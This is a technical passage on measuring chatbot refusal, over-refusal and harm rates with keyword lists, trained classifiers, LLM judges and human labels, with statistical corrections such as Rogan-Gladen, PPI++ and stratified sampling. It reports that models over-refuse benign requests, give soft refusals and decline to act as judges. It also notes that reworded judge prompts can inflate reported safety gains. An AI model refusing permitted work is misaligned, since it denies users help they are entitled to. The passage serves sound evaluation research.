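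Missed refusals can be a bigger problem than false flags. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared keyword matching with human labels on 200 replies. Of the replies that keyword matching flagged, 93.0% were refusals (its positive predictive value), but it caught only 56.4% of all refusals (its sensitivity). It missed 41 of 94, mostly ones with indirect wording. A trained classifier from SORRY-Bench, a refusal test set, caught 92.6% of refusals and labeled 90.0% of all replies correctly. The two human annotators agreed with each other on 90.5%.

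Rao and colleagues tested several methods on two sets of human-labelled replies. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number out of 100.

| Refusal detector | Replies to *XSTEST* prompts | WildGuard's own test set |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 71.0 | 66.3 |
| LibrAI-LongFormer, an earlier trained classifier | 74.3 | 70.1 |
| WildGuard | 92.8 | 88.6 |
| GPT-4 with written instructions | 98.1 | 92.4 |

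WildGuard is small enough for researchers to run themselves, and in one pass it labels whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is a refusal and whether the reply is harmful. Its scores may be somewhat too high, because its own test set came from the same synthetic sources as much of its training data, and the *XSTEST* set kept only replies on which the annotators agreed. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, on replies to *XSTEST* prompts, WildGuard matched the human label 96.3% of the time when the annotators agreed, but 89.5% of the time across all replies, using the majority label.

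Classifiers can also lose context. Pasch trained one that sorted replies into the five categories with 88% accuracy, but it read only the first 200 characters of each prompt. That is enough for many questions, but in a long role-play prompt the actual request may come much later.

Language-model judges need no training data, and a researcher can give them the same codebook that human labelers use. Li and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 their definitions and 25 examples, and it chose the right level of compliance for 95 of 100 replies. It was less reliable at judging whether a refusal provided a useful alternative, matching the human label 83% of the time. This is a weakness for measuring over-refusal because a model may decline the literal request and then offer something close to it.

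Some model judges find refusals in replies that people read as answers. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), a panel of three models matched the human majority on 45 of 50 replies. In each of the other five, the panel reported a refusal, while the annotators decided two to one that there was none. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests*, seven of the eight disagreements were of the same kind. But judges can also miss refusals. Röttger and colleagues labelled Llama 2's replies to safe prompts by hand and found 59.6% full or partial refusals, while GPT-4 found only 36%, largely because it failed to recognise partial refusals.

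Rewording a judge's instructions can change the results a great deal. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), one Claude Sonnet judge assessed six models with 12 versions of its prompt. It labeled between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's replies as harmful, depending on the prompt. Across the six models, most of the variation came from rewording that left the structure and framing of the instructions unchanged. A developer that edits its judge prompt between two releases could therefore report a large improvement in safety when the model hasn't changed. Freezing the prompt, as Williams and colleagues did, prevents this but doesn't show that the original wording was right.

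Models used as judges sometimes refuse to classify a reply. GPT-4 declined to classify 11 very unsafe replies in the *XSTEST* study, and the researchers counted these as full compliance. When Kireyev evaluated conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, OpenAI's content filter rejected some calls to the main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, so Kireyev used WildGuard's labels for those conversations. Dropping them would probably have removed some of the conversations most relevant to under-refusal.

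Where both of Kireyev's judges gave a label, they agreed on 89% of first replies. That sounds high, but most replies in ordinary traffic are not refusals, so two judges will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 if two labellers agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always agree. Suppose each labeller called 10% of replies refusals. They would agree by chance on 82% of replies (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so an observed agreement of 89% would give a kappa of only about 0.39.

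The amount of disagreement also varies between models. In 7,348 risky WildChat conversations with GPT-4o-mini, Kireyev's main label counted 978 refusals (13.3%), while WildGuard alone counted 339 (4.6%). Kireyev attributes the gap to soft refusals, in which the model declines one thing and supplies another. If a new model gives more soft refusals than its predecessor, the two judges could disagree about whether refusals rose or fell.

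Human labels are the standard for all these comparisons, but people disagree too. Mishra and colleagues had two annotators label 1,050 replies. They agreed on 92.57% of them, yet one found 161 harmful replies and the other found 103, so the first annotator's harm rate was more than 50% higher. Practice helps coders agree. Li and colleagues revised their codebook over three rounds of pilot coding, after which two coders agreed on the level of compliance in all 100 test replies. Pasch worked alone and used GPT-4-turbo as a second labeller; agreement between the two had a kappa of 0.67. A recheck of 50 disagreements confirmed the human label in 49, but an independent reviewer might have confirmed fewer.

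Researchers often prepare human annotators more thoroughly than they instruct model judges. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) acknowledges that its human annotators had a detailed rubric and worked examples that its model judges lacked, so some of the judges' apparent errors may have come from the difference in instructions.

### Why the request is harder to label

Rao and colleagues report Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more people, for each of their labels. It was 0.72 for whether the reply was a refusal, 0.55 for whether the request was harmful and 0.50 for whether the reply was harmful. GPT-4's labels matched human votes 95% of the time on refusal, 92% on request harm and 82% on reply harm. People can mostly see whether a model did what the user asked, but they agree less about harm, which they have to judge to decide whether a refusal or an answer was wrong.

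Harmful replies were slightly harder to label than harmful requests in this study. But real requests are probably harder to label than the test requests, which language models wrote to be either harmful or benign. Real users write fragments, continue old conversations and leave out their reasons.

A tenant and a burglar can use the same words to ask how to open a lock without a key. If the user gives a reason, the labeller can't verify it. Rao and colleagues' instructions include the example of a user who claims to be helping with research on hate speech and wants abusive emails for a friend to send to people. The stated purpose contradicts the request, so labellers should mark it as harmful. If the stated purpose fit the request better, the labeller would have to decide how much weight to give it.

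Dual-use requests are hard to label even when the intent is clear, because an answer written for an honest researcher can also help someone who would misuse it. The dual-use prompts in *RefusalBench* described legitimate protein research, but it was still debatable which ones a model should decline. The labeller has to judge how much the answer adds to freely available information, which may take a specialist.

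Logs also leave out facts that would settle the question. A labeller often doesn't know the user's age, job or country, and may not see an attached file or earlier conversations. Under the MLCommons guidelines, annotators fill some of these gaps by assuming a general-purpose assistant and a user in North America or Western Europe. This makes labels more consistent, but many users in a worldwide log live elsewhere, and some requests are lawful in one country and criminal in another.

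Automatic judges have the same difficulty. *Blind Refusal* (2026) studied requests for help in getting around unjust or absurd rules. Its judge agreed closely with two human reviewers on whether a model helped, deflected or refused, with kappas of 0.89 and 0.93. On whether a case involved harm, the kappas were only 0.56 and 0.50, because the judge flagged harm too often. But whenever it reported no harm, the reviewers' consensus was the same. An analyst who used such a judge to pick out benign requests would rarely mistake a harmful request for a benign one, but would miss some over-refusals.

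### One request under two policies

Suppose a parent writes that they are worried about who their 15-year-old daughter is talking to, and asks how to read her messages without her knowing. The model declines. It instead suggests parental controls that the daughter knows about and offers advice on raising the subject with her.

This reply is a refusal under all three sets of definitions above. Whether it was a mistake depends on the policy. One company might let parents monitor the accounts of their own children under 18, while another might forbid help with secretly reading anyone's messages.

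| | Parents may monitor their children | No secret reading of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Label for the request | Benign | Harmful |
| Model declines and suggests open controls | Over-refusal | Correct refusal |
| Model explains how to do it secretly | Correct answer | Under-refusal |

Both policies are defensible. Parents are responsible for their children, which favours the permissive policy, but the "daughter" may really be a partner and the model can't check, which favours the strict one.

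The choice affects both published rates. In the earlier example of a million turns, suppose 1,000 of the benign requests were of this kind, and the model refused 600 and answered 400. Under the permissive policy, the over-refusal rate is 0.2% and the under-refusal rate is 10%, as before. The strict policy counts those 1,000 requests as harmful, so the over-refusal rate falls to 0.14% (1,390 of 994,000) and the under-refusal rate rises to 15% (900 of 6,000), although the model's replies are the same.

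How a safety classifier treats ambiguous cases can affect both kinds of error. NVIDIA's Aegis-Guard labels such cases "Needs Caution", which its defensive version treats as harmful and its permissive version treats as benign. Rao and colleagues used each version to filter the same chatbot's conversations on a set of adversarial prompts. With the defensive version, 12.4% of harmful prompts succeeded and the system refused 16.0% of benign ones. With the permissive version, 32.7% of harmful prompts succeeded and the system refused 3.6% of benign ones.

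Comparing companies is hard when each company's model is judged by that company's own policy, because a company can report few under-refusals simply by forbidding very little.

A single common policy removes that advantage, but it favours whichever company's rules resemble it. Sheahan and Carroll dropped OpenAI's internal categories when they compared models from four companies, because the companies draw different boundaries around permissible content. Instead, they used GPT-5.4 to flag anything it judged misaligned. This still applies a policy, but an unwritten one, so readers can't check whether a flagged reply broke its own developer's rules.

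### Who reads the logs

Applying any of these protocols to private traffic requires a person or a program to read it. In Williams and colleagues' study, software removed account identifiers and identifiable information before the evaluations, GPT-5 graders supplied all the misbehaviour labels, and the researchers published only aggregate rates. Outsiders can't relabel a sample of those conversations, because companies usually can't share them.

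Removing personal details protects users but can make a request harder to judge. If a user asks for an address and the name is missing, a labeller may not know whether the request concerns a government office, a celebrity or a former girlfriend.

Relying on a model also makes some errors hard to detect. Williams and colleagues used the same graders to make their forecasts and to check them against production traffic. This is a fair test of forecasting, but if a grader misses a certain kind of harmful answer in both, the forecast can look accurate even though the predicted and measured rates are too low. They note that their graders "have been validated but may be imperfect". A person reading a sample could catch the missed answers, as well as new kinds of evasive reply that the grader's instructions don't mention.

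A judge may also favour models from its own developer. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge this risk in their comparison of companies. When they repeated the comparison with OpenAI's o3 as the judge, the ranking of 15 models hardly changed. But their first judge also came from OpenAI, so the check can't rule out a preference that both judges share.

Model judges can read far more conversations than people can, and using them spares people from spending a working day reading descriptions of abuse. The MLCommons guidelines tell annotators to take regular breaks and monitor their own mental wellbeing. Inside a company, a model judge may also have access to the tested model's private reasoning, which could show whether the model declined because of suspected danger or because it lacked a tool. Outside researchers generally have to infer the reason from the reply.

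One compromise is to have people read only some of the conversations. For ToxicChat, a labelled set of 10,166 real exchanges with the Vicuna chatbot, automatic tools first set aside conversations that were probably harmless. According to von Recum and colleagues, this cut the annotation work by 60%, and four annotators voted on the rest. However, any harmful conversation that the tools set aside counts as harmless.

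Another compromise is to have people label a random sample of conversations from users who have explicitly agreed to human review, and to use a model for everything else. Comparing the model's labels with the human ones on that sample gives the model's error rates, which an analyst needs to correct its counts. Those error rates may not hold for users who declined, whose conversations are probably more private and may be harder to judge.

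## Correcting the rates for labelling mistakes

The effect of a judge's errors on a measured rate depends on how common the behaviour is. The model in the million-turn example gives 500 harmful answers, a prevalence of 0.05%. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% reads every turn. It catches 450 of the 500 harmful answers and wrongly flags about 1,000 of the 999,500 harmless turns. That makes about 1,450 flags and a raw rate of 0.145%, almost three times the true rate. The judge has labelled 99.9% of turns correctly, but its positive predictive value, the share of flags that are right, is only 31%.

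The same judge would look excellent on a test set in which half the replies were harmful:

| True prevalence | Raw flagged rate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 4.6% | 98% |
| 0.5% | 0.55% | 82% |
| 0.05% | 0.145% | 31% |
| 0.005% | 0.104% | 4% |

Between the last two rows, harm falls by 90% but the raw rate falls by only about a quarter, so a developer tracking the raw rate would greatly underestimate the improvement.

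Social media companies have the same problem. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system Pinterest uses to estimate each day what share of views go to content that breaks a policy. They calculate that when the prevalence and the false-positive rate are both 0.1%, about half of all flags are wrong. Missed violations distort the rate less, because a judge that misses 10% of them can lower it by only 10%. Pinterest therefore tunes its labelling prompts mainly to avoid false positives. It treats a sudden rise as suspect until the model has labelled the same sample again and policy experts have checked the flagged items that affect the estimate most.

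A false-positive rate of 0.1% is hard to reach for some kinds of harm. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) tested language models as judges of covert manipulation, such as false appeals to authority. Even when GPT-4.1 was given the kind of manipulation to look for, it wrongly flagged 10% of clean replies on average and missed 12% of manipulative ones. At those rates, about 90% of its flags would be correct on a test set with equal numbers of clean and manipulative replies, but fewer than 1 in 200 would be correct if only 0.05% of replies were manipulative.

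Manipulation is probably harder to recognise than most disallowed content, and some published rates for other content imply judges with much lower false-positive rates. A judge's false positives are among the turns it flags, so its false-positive rate can't be much higher than its flagged rate. OpenAI forecast about 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.6. If that is a grader's uncorrected output, like the rates that Williams and colleagues report, the grader wrongly flags at most about 9 harmless turns in 100,000. But readers can't tell whether few or most of the 8.6 are mistakes.

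### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the analyst knows both of the judge's error rates, some algebra recovers the true prevalence. Let *θ* be the true prevalence, *p* the flagged rate, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-positive rate. The flags consist of harmful turns that the judge caught and harmless turns that it flagged by mistake:

*p* = *sθ* + *f*(1 − *θ*)

Collecting the terms in *θ* gives *p* − *f* = (*s* − *f*)*θ*, and so

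*θ* = (*p* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges. In the example, the correction gives (0.145% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), or 0.05%, which is the true rate.

The correction works this well only because the example supplies the exact error rates. It subtracts more than two-thirds of the raw rate, so a small mistake in *f* has a large effect. If the analyst assumes a false-positive rate of 0.1% but the real rate is 0.12%, the judge flags about 1,650 turns and the corrected prevalence is 0.072%, which is 44% too high. If the real rate is 0.08%, the result is 44% too low, and if it is 0.05%, the corrected prevalence is negative. A mistake about sensitivity matters far less. If the judge catches 80% of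 harmful answers instead of the assumed 90%, the corrected figure is only 11% too low.

Measuring the false-positive rate with a standard error of 0.02 percentage points takes about 25,000 human-labelled harmless turns, of which the judge will wrongly flag about 25. Reading those turns at a minute each takes more than 400 hours. Even then, the standard error is two-fifths of the prevalence the analyst wants to estimate.

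The false-positive rate depends on what users ask, so an analyst can't safely save this work by taking the rate from an existing test set. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 10% of replies to the 5,000 borderline requests in the example and 0.05% of replies to the 990,000 ordinary ones. This gives 995 false flags, or 0.1%. If the hospital network joins and the borderline requests triple, there are 1,990 false flags and the rate doubles to 0.2%, even though the judge is the same. An analyst who still subtracted 0.1% would report a prevalence of 0.16%, more than three times the truth. An analyst who used a rate from a test set full of borderline prompts would subtract too much and report too low a prevalence. Dobi and colleagues avoid both errors by drawing the turns for human checking from the same random sample that the judge labels.

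Lee and colleagues point out that the correction works even if the human-labelled set has a different share of harmful answers from the traffic, as long as *s* and *f* are the same in both. An analyst can therefore add known harmful answers to the set to measure sensitivity, which helps because 25,000 random turns would contain only 12 or 13. Few are needed, because in this example the variance given by Lee and colleagues' formula is lowest with about 210 labels on harmless turns for every label on a harmful answer.

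The correction isn't always worth making. Pinterest corrects the raw rate only if the false-positive rate is more than about a tenth of the raw rate, or if the gap between the judge and human reviewers is close to the smallest change the company wants to detect. In the example, the false-positive rate is about 70% of the raw rate, so an uncorrected figure would be badly wrong.

No formula can correct the rate if the judge flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their company's food-ordering chatbot, whose automatic quality check passed all 100 conversations in one batch. Human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in the same conversations. The judge had often described such problems in its notes, but the pass-or-fail check never used the judge's scores. An analyst should therefore measure the error rates of the exact output used to calculate the published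 rate.

An analyst can reasonably report a negative prevalence estimate as zero for a single category. But if a developer tracks 20 rare harms, sets every negative estimate to zero and adds them up, the total will be too high, because this removes errors in only one direction. It is better to add the estimates before setting any negative result to zero.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another method corrects the rate without estimating sensitivity or the false-positive rate separately. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a large set of machine predictions with a small set of trusted labels. For a chatbot, the judge labels all the turns and people label a random sample of them. The analyst then measures how much the judge overcounts on the human-labelled sample and subtracts that from its rate on the rest:

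estimate = judge's rate on the large set − (judge's rate on the sample − human rate on the sample)

Suppose people label 25,000 random turns and find 13 harmful answers, while the judge flags 36 turns in the same sample. The judge has overcounted by 23 in 25,000, or 0.092 percentage points. Subtracting this from 0.145% gives an estimate of 0.053%.

The 95% confidence interval combines the uncertainty from both sets:

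estimate ± 1.96 × √(*V*<sub>d</sub>/*n* + *V*<sub>j</sub>/*N*)

Here *n* is the number of human-labelled turns and *N* is the number that only the judge has labelled. *V*<sub>j</sub> is the variance of the judge's labels, where a flag counts as 1 and no flag as 0. Subtracting the human label from the judge's gives 1 for a false positive, −1 for a miss and 0 when they agree, and *V*<sub>d</sub> is the variance of that difference. Since *N* is usually huge, the width depends mostly on how often the judge and the humans disagree.

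The method doesn't assume the judge is accurate. A bad judge widens the interval but doesn't bias the estimate. However, according to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026), the human-labelled turns must come from the same population as the rest. This fails if labellers can read only the conversations of users who agreed to it, and those users ask different things from other users. The judge must also be independent of the human labels. If a team rewrites the judge's prompt until it agrees with the 25,000 labels, and then uses the same labels to correct for its errors, the judge will look more accurate than it is on the other turns. Song and colleagues call this "double-dipping". Like the interval for any other rate, the simple interval must also be corrected for repeat users.

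For rare harms, even a valid estimate may gain little from the judge. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give variance formulas for the main methods. Applying them to the example, with 25,000 random turns labelled by people and a million by the judge, gives these approximate intervals around the true 0.05%:

| Method | Standard error, in percentage points | 95% interval |
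|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0.014 | 0.022% to 0.078% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.023 | 0.005% to 0.095% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.021 | 0.009% to 0.091% |
| PPI++ | 0.012 | 0.026% to 0.074% |

In the example, the Rogan-Gladen correction and plain prediction-powered inference both do worse than ignoring the judge's million labels and using the human labels alone. According to Song and colleagues, plain prediction-powered inference beats human labels alone only when the variance of the judge's labels is less than twice their covariance with the true labels. For a rare harm, this amounts to requiring that more than half of the judge's flags are right, and here only 31% are.

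PPI++, a later version of the method, solves this by giving the judge less weight. It multiplies the judge's contribution by whatever number makes the interval narrowest, which is close to 0 for a useless judge. Here the best weight is about 0.3. At that weight, adding the judge's million automatic labels makes the 25,000 human labels only as informative as about 34,000. With the same error rates but a more common target, such as refusals, which make up 0.65% of turns, the 25,000 labels would be as informative as about 100,000.

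Lee and colleagues found a similar limit when they tested seven language models as judges of which of two chatbot replies people preferred. None was accurate enough for the Rogan-Gladen estimate to beat an estimate from human labels alone.

The choice of method depends partly on where the human labels come from. PPI++ is the better choice when people can label a fresh random sample of the traffic. Lee and colleagues show that if the labels come from an older set with a different share of harmful answers, prediction-powered inference is biased, while the Rogan-Gladen correction is not, provided the judge's error rates have stayed the same. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a third method, which fits the failure rate and the judge's error rates together by constrained maximum likelihood and could be useful when the analyst knows roughly how bad the judge might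 be.

All of these methods treat the human labels as correct. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) warns that common ways of collecting and combining human ratings can give misleading results for the system under test. This problem is worse when harms are rare. If an annotator wrongly marks 1 in 1,000 harmless replies as harmful, the "true" rate will be as inflated as the judge's was. Having a second person reread only the replies marked harmful takes little work, since they would be a few dozen of the 25,000.

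### Why over-refusal is easier to measure

An analyst can estimate over-refusal with far fewer labels by finding the refusals automatically and having people check only those. A refusal detector with the same error rates as the judge above would find 5,841 of the 6,490 refusals in the example. It would also flag about 994 answers by mistake, so 85% of its 6,835 flags would be correct. Kireyev paid about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations for refusal labels, so a million single-turn conversations would cost about $300 to screen.

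People then read a random 1,000 of the flagged turns, discard anything that isn't a refusal, and decide whether each remaining request was benign. About 262 of the 1,000 will be over-refusals. Applying that share to all 6,835 flags gives 1,791 over-refusals, or 0.18% of benign requests, with a 95% interval from about 0.16% to 0.20%. The detector's false positives no longer inflate the rate, because people have removed them. This method estimates the rate to within about 10% of its value using 1,000 labels, whereas 25,000 random labels left the prevalence of harmful answers uncertain by more than half.

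Errors in the denominator also have little effect on the over-refusal rate. Nearly all requests are benign, so the analyst needs only a rough estimate of how many are harmful. If 1% of requests were harmful rather than 0.5%, the same 1,990 over-refusals would give a rate of 0.201% instead of 0.200%. Mistakes in labelling requests affect the under-refusal rate much more. A judge of requests with 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-positive rate would label 4,500 harmful requests and 995 benign ones as harmful. The model refuses most of the harmful requests but answers nearly all of the benign ones, so its under-refusal rate would appear to be about 26% when it is really 10%.

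Nobody reads the refusals that the detector misses, so they are the remaining source of error in the over-refusal rate. A detector with 90% sensitivity turns a true rate of 0.2% into 0.18%, and dividing by 0.9 corrects it. The keyword list that caught only 56% of refusals would have given 0.11%. These errors matter, but they only lower the rate, and by no more than the share of over-refusals missed.

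Dividing by the detector's overall sensitivity gives the right rate only if the detector misses over-refusals as often as other refusals, and it may well miss them more often. A model is likely to explicitly refuse a request for bomb instructions, but it may answer an innocent question about medication with vague advice to see a doctor. Suppose the detector catches 95% of correct refusals and 60% of over-refusals, and its overall sensitivity is 84%. The analyst finds 1,194 over-refusals, divides by 0.84 and reports a rate of 0.14%, still well below the true 0.2%.

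The detector's sensitivity is difficult to measure. In the original example, the 993,165 unflagged turns include 649 missed refusals, so a random sample of 10,000 of those turns would contain only six or seven. It is more practical to run a second, looser detector and have people read the turns that only the second one flags. This will find many of the evasive replies, but not those that both detectors miss.

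Analysts can use the same approach for harmful answers. If they read all 1,450 flagged turns, they would confirm 450 as harmful, a prevalence of 0.045%. This takes about 6% of the labelling work needed for the random sample. The result is a useful lower limit, and in this example it is much closer to the true rate than the raw rate is.

### Comparing two models with one judge

Developers often care less about the exact rate than about whether a new model is better than the old one. A biased judge can still answer that question if it makes the same errors on both models. Subtracting one model's flagged rate from the other's cancels the false positives they have in common:

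*p*<sub>old</sub> − *p*<sub>new</sub> = (*s* − *f*)(*θ*<sub>old</sub> − *θ*<sub>new</sub>)

As long as the judge is better than chance, *s* − *f* (known as Youden's *J*) is positive and the safer model has the lower flagged rate. For the judge above, *J* is about 0.9, so the gap between two models' flagged rates is about 90% of the true gap in percentage points. Relative changes are distorted much more. If the old model gave 1,000 harmful answers per million turns and the new one gives 500, the true rate has halved, but the flagged rate falls by only 24%, from 0.190% to 0.145%.

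False positives can also make forecasts look more accurate than they are. Williams and colleagues measure their forecasting error as the ratio between the predicted and observed rates, using the same graders for both. With a judge like this one, a forecast off by a factor of two would appear to be off by a factor of only 1.3. Their graders may well have far fewer false positives, but a close match between two raw rates is weaker evidence of an accurate forecast when false positives could make up much of each rate.

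The comparison can rank the models in the wrong order if the judge's errors differ between them. Suppose the new model writes longer and franker replies about drugs and self-harm, and the judge wrongly flags 0.15% of its harmless turns, compared with 0.10% for the old model. The judge then flags 0.195% of the new model's turns and 0.190% of the old one's, so the new model looks slightly worse although it gives half as many harmful answers. When sensitivity is the same for both models, the ranking is correct only if the difference in false-positive rates is smaller than roughly the sensitivity times the true gap, a product of 0.045 percentage points in this example.

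*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a reversal of this kind in real data. Language models judged whether two other models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, had answered exam questions correctly. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw labels from one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. The Rogan-Gladen correction, applied with the same error rates for both models, put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded any result in its favour. The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (*J* was 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen), and dividing by a small *J* magnified the mismatch.

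Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence but widened the interval, which ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++ with separate labels for each model got the direction right but made the gap about three times too large. In mathematics, the two models were nearly tied and *J* did not differ clearly between them, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind. The lack of a clear difference in *J* is therefore not enough to justify using one set of labels for both models.

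These judges were much weaker than the one in the million-turn example, and correct exam answers are not rare. A good judge of harmful content would magnify errors less through *J*. But because harmful content is rare, a difference of a few hundredths of a percentage point in the judge's false positive rate between models can outweigh the real gap. Fiedler recommends that anyone comparing models publish the judge's error rates for each one, with confidence intervals, and state whether the models shared a set of human labels.

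For rare harms, reading a sample of each model's flagged answers may be the safeguard that needs the least labelling. In the reversed example, the old model has about 1,900 flags, of which 47% are right, and the new one has about 1,950, of which 23% are right. Suppose people read 300 flagged answers from each model without knowing which model wrote them. They would find confirmed harmful-answer rates of about 0.090% for the old model and 0.045% for the new one, each give or take 0.01 percentage points. These 600 labels would restore the correct ranking, whatever the two false-positive rates were.

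That check can't detect a difference in the judge's sensitivity. If the new model wrote its harmful answers less directly and the judge caught only half of them, readers would confirm 250 instead of 450, and the model would look safer than it is. The other 250 would be about 1 in 4,000 of the turns that the judge passed.

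## Estimating harms too rare for a random sample

Even if every label were correct, an estimated rate would still depend on which turns were sampled. This sampling error is small for common behaviour such as refusals, but a random sample of ordinary size may contain few or no harmful answers. From here on, we assume that all labels are correct, so sampling error is the only difficulty.

### When the sample contains no harmful answers

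If an analyst labels *n* random turns and finds nothing harmful, the true rate may still be above zero. At a true rate *θ*, the chance that all *n* turns are harmless is (1 − *θ*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *θ* gives a 95% upper bound on the rate of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is known as the rule of three. If the sample contains one harmful turn, the bound is about 4.7/*n*, and with two it is about 6.3/*n*.

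Finding no harmful answers in a random sample of 100,000 turns rules out only rates above 0.003%. A product that handles 100 million turns a day could get this result and still give up to 3,000 harmful answers daily.

The rule assumes that the turns are independent. In the earlier example with repeat users, 100,000 turns were equivalent to about 9,200 independent ones, so the bound would be 0.033%.

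It also assumes that one case is enough to notice the problem. That is reasonable for a known harm with a written definition, but people can easily overlook a single case of a kind of misbehaviour nobody has described yet. Williams and colleagues allowed for this when they searched about 700,000 items of GPT-5.4 traffic for new kinds of misbehaviour. The rule of three would have given a bound of 0.0004%. Instead, they assumed that their audit would reliably surface a new type only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for as many as ten new types. This raised the bound to about 0.003%, the same as for one known harm in a sample of about 100,000 items.

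### How many turns a given precision takes

In the million-turn example, 0.05% of turns contain harmful answers, so a random sample of 10,000 turns contains five on average. By chance, a sample could instead contain one or ten, which would give an estimate of 0.01% or 0.1%.

For a rare harm, the standard error as a fraction of the rate is about 1/√(*nθ*). Since *nθ* is the expected number of cases, precision depends almost entirely on how many harmful answers the sample contains.

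| Random turns labelled | Expected harmful answers | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | 45% |
| 50,000 | 25 | 20% |
| 200,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 800,000 | 400 | 5% |

At a minute per turn, labeling 200,000 turns would take more than 3,300 hours. If the harm were ten times rarer, reaching the same 10% precision would require labeling two million turns, twice as many as the chatbot in the example handles.

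Comparing two models also takes large samples. Suppose a new model halves the rate from 0.05% to 0.025%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, an analyst would need about 94,000 random turns from each model.

### Sampling risky turns more heavily

Stratified sampling reduces this work by dividing the traffic into groups, or strata, and sampling the risky ones more heavily. The analyst then weights each group's result by its true share of the traffic.

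Suppose an automatic filter marks 1% of the million turns as risky, and those 10,000 turns contain 400 of the 500 harmful answers. People then label random samples of 2,000 marked turns and 8,000 unmarked turns.

| | Marked | Unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| Turns in the traffic | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Harmful answers among them | 400 (4%) | 100 (0.01%) |
| Turns labelled | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Expected harmful answers found | 80 | 0.8 |
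| Turns that each labelled turn represents | 5 | 124 |
| Share of the estimate's variance | 13% | 87% |

If people find 80 harmful answers among the marked turns and one among the unmarked, the estimated prevalence is

0.01 × (80 / 2,000) + 0.99 × (1 / 8,000) = 0.052%

Counting 81 harmful answers in 10,000 labels without weighting would give 0.81%, about 16 times the true rate.

The variance of the weighted estimate is the sum of a term for each group. With *W* for the group's share of the traffic, *p* for its rate of harmful answers and *n* for its number of labels, each term is

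*W*² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*

The stratified sample's standard error is about 0.012 percentage points, or 24% of the true rate. A random sample of 10,000 turns has a standard error of 45% of the true rate, and it would take about 35,000 randomly sampled labels to match the stratified sample's precision.

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the unmarked group, although it contains only a fifth of the harmful answers. Each harmful answer sampled from this group represents 124 turns, so finding one more or one fewer by chance changes the estimate by 0.012 percentage points, about a quarter of the true rate.

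The unmarked group can also make the result look more precise than it is. In about 45% of samples drawn this way, the 8,000 unmarked turns contain no harmful answers. Applying the variance formula to the observed counts then amounts to assuming that the unmarked rate is exactly zero. With 80 finds among the marked turns, the estimate is 0.04% and the calculated 95% interval runs from 0.031% to 0.049%, which excludes the true rate of 0.05%. It is safer to apply the rule of three to the unmarked group, which gives a rate of up to 3 in 8,000. At that rate, the 990,000 unmarked turns could contain about 370 harmful answers. Adding the 400 estimated from the marked group gives an upper limit of roughly 0.077% for the overall rate.

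### Choosing the sampling probabilities

A filter usually produces a score for every turn, so the analyst can give each turn its own chance of selection. The general formula, called inverse-probability weighting, is

estimated prevalence = (1/*N*) × Σ *y*<sub>i</sub> / *π*<sub>i</sub>

Here *N* is the number of turns in the traffic, and the sum runs over the labelled turns. The label *y*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if turn *i* contains a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, and *π*<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the sampling plan selects that turn. In the example, *π* is 0.2 for marked turns and about 0.008 for unmarked ones. The estimate is unbiased no matter how poor the filter is, as long as the analyst knows every *π* and none is zero.

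For a fixed number of labels and a rare harm, the variance is smallest when *π* is proportional to the square root of the chance that the turn is harmful. A marked turn in the example is about 400 times as likely to be harmful as an unmarked one, so it should be about 20 times as likely to enter the sample. That would mean about 1,700 marked turns and 8,300 unmarked ones, close to the split already used.

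Labelling far more marked turns than unmarked ones can make the estimate less precise. With 9,000 marked turns and only 1,000 unmarked ones, the relative standard error would be about 63%, worse than with plain random sampling. Improving the filter helps much more than fine-tuning the split. If the marked 1% contained 475 of the 500 harmful answers, the original split would give a relative standard error of about 15%.

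Pinterest's daily measurement system uses the same principle. Dobi and colleagues set each item's sampling weight to its number of views multiplied by (*s*<sup>*γ*</sup> + *ε*), where *s* is a risk score from the company's safety models. The exponent *γ* controls how strongly the sample favours risky items, and the small constant *ε* gives even items with tiny scores some chance of selection. Items without a score get a typical one, so new content isn't left out.

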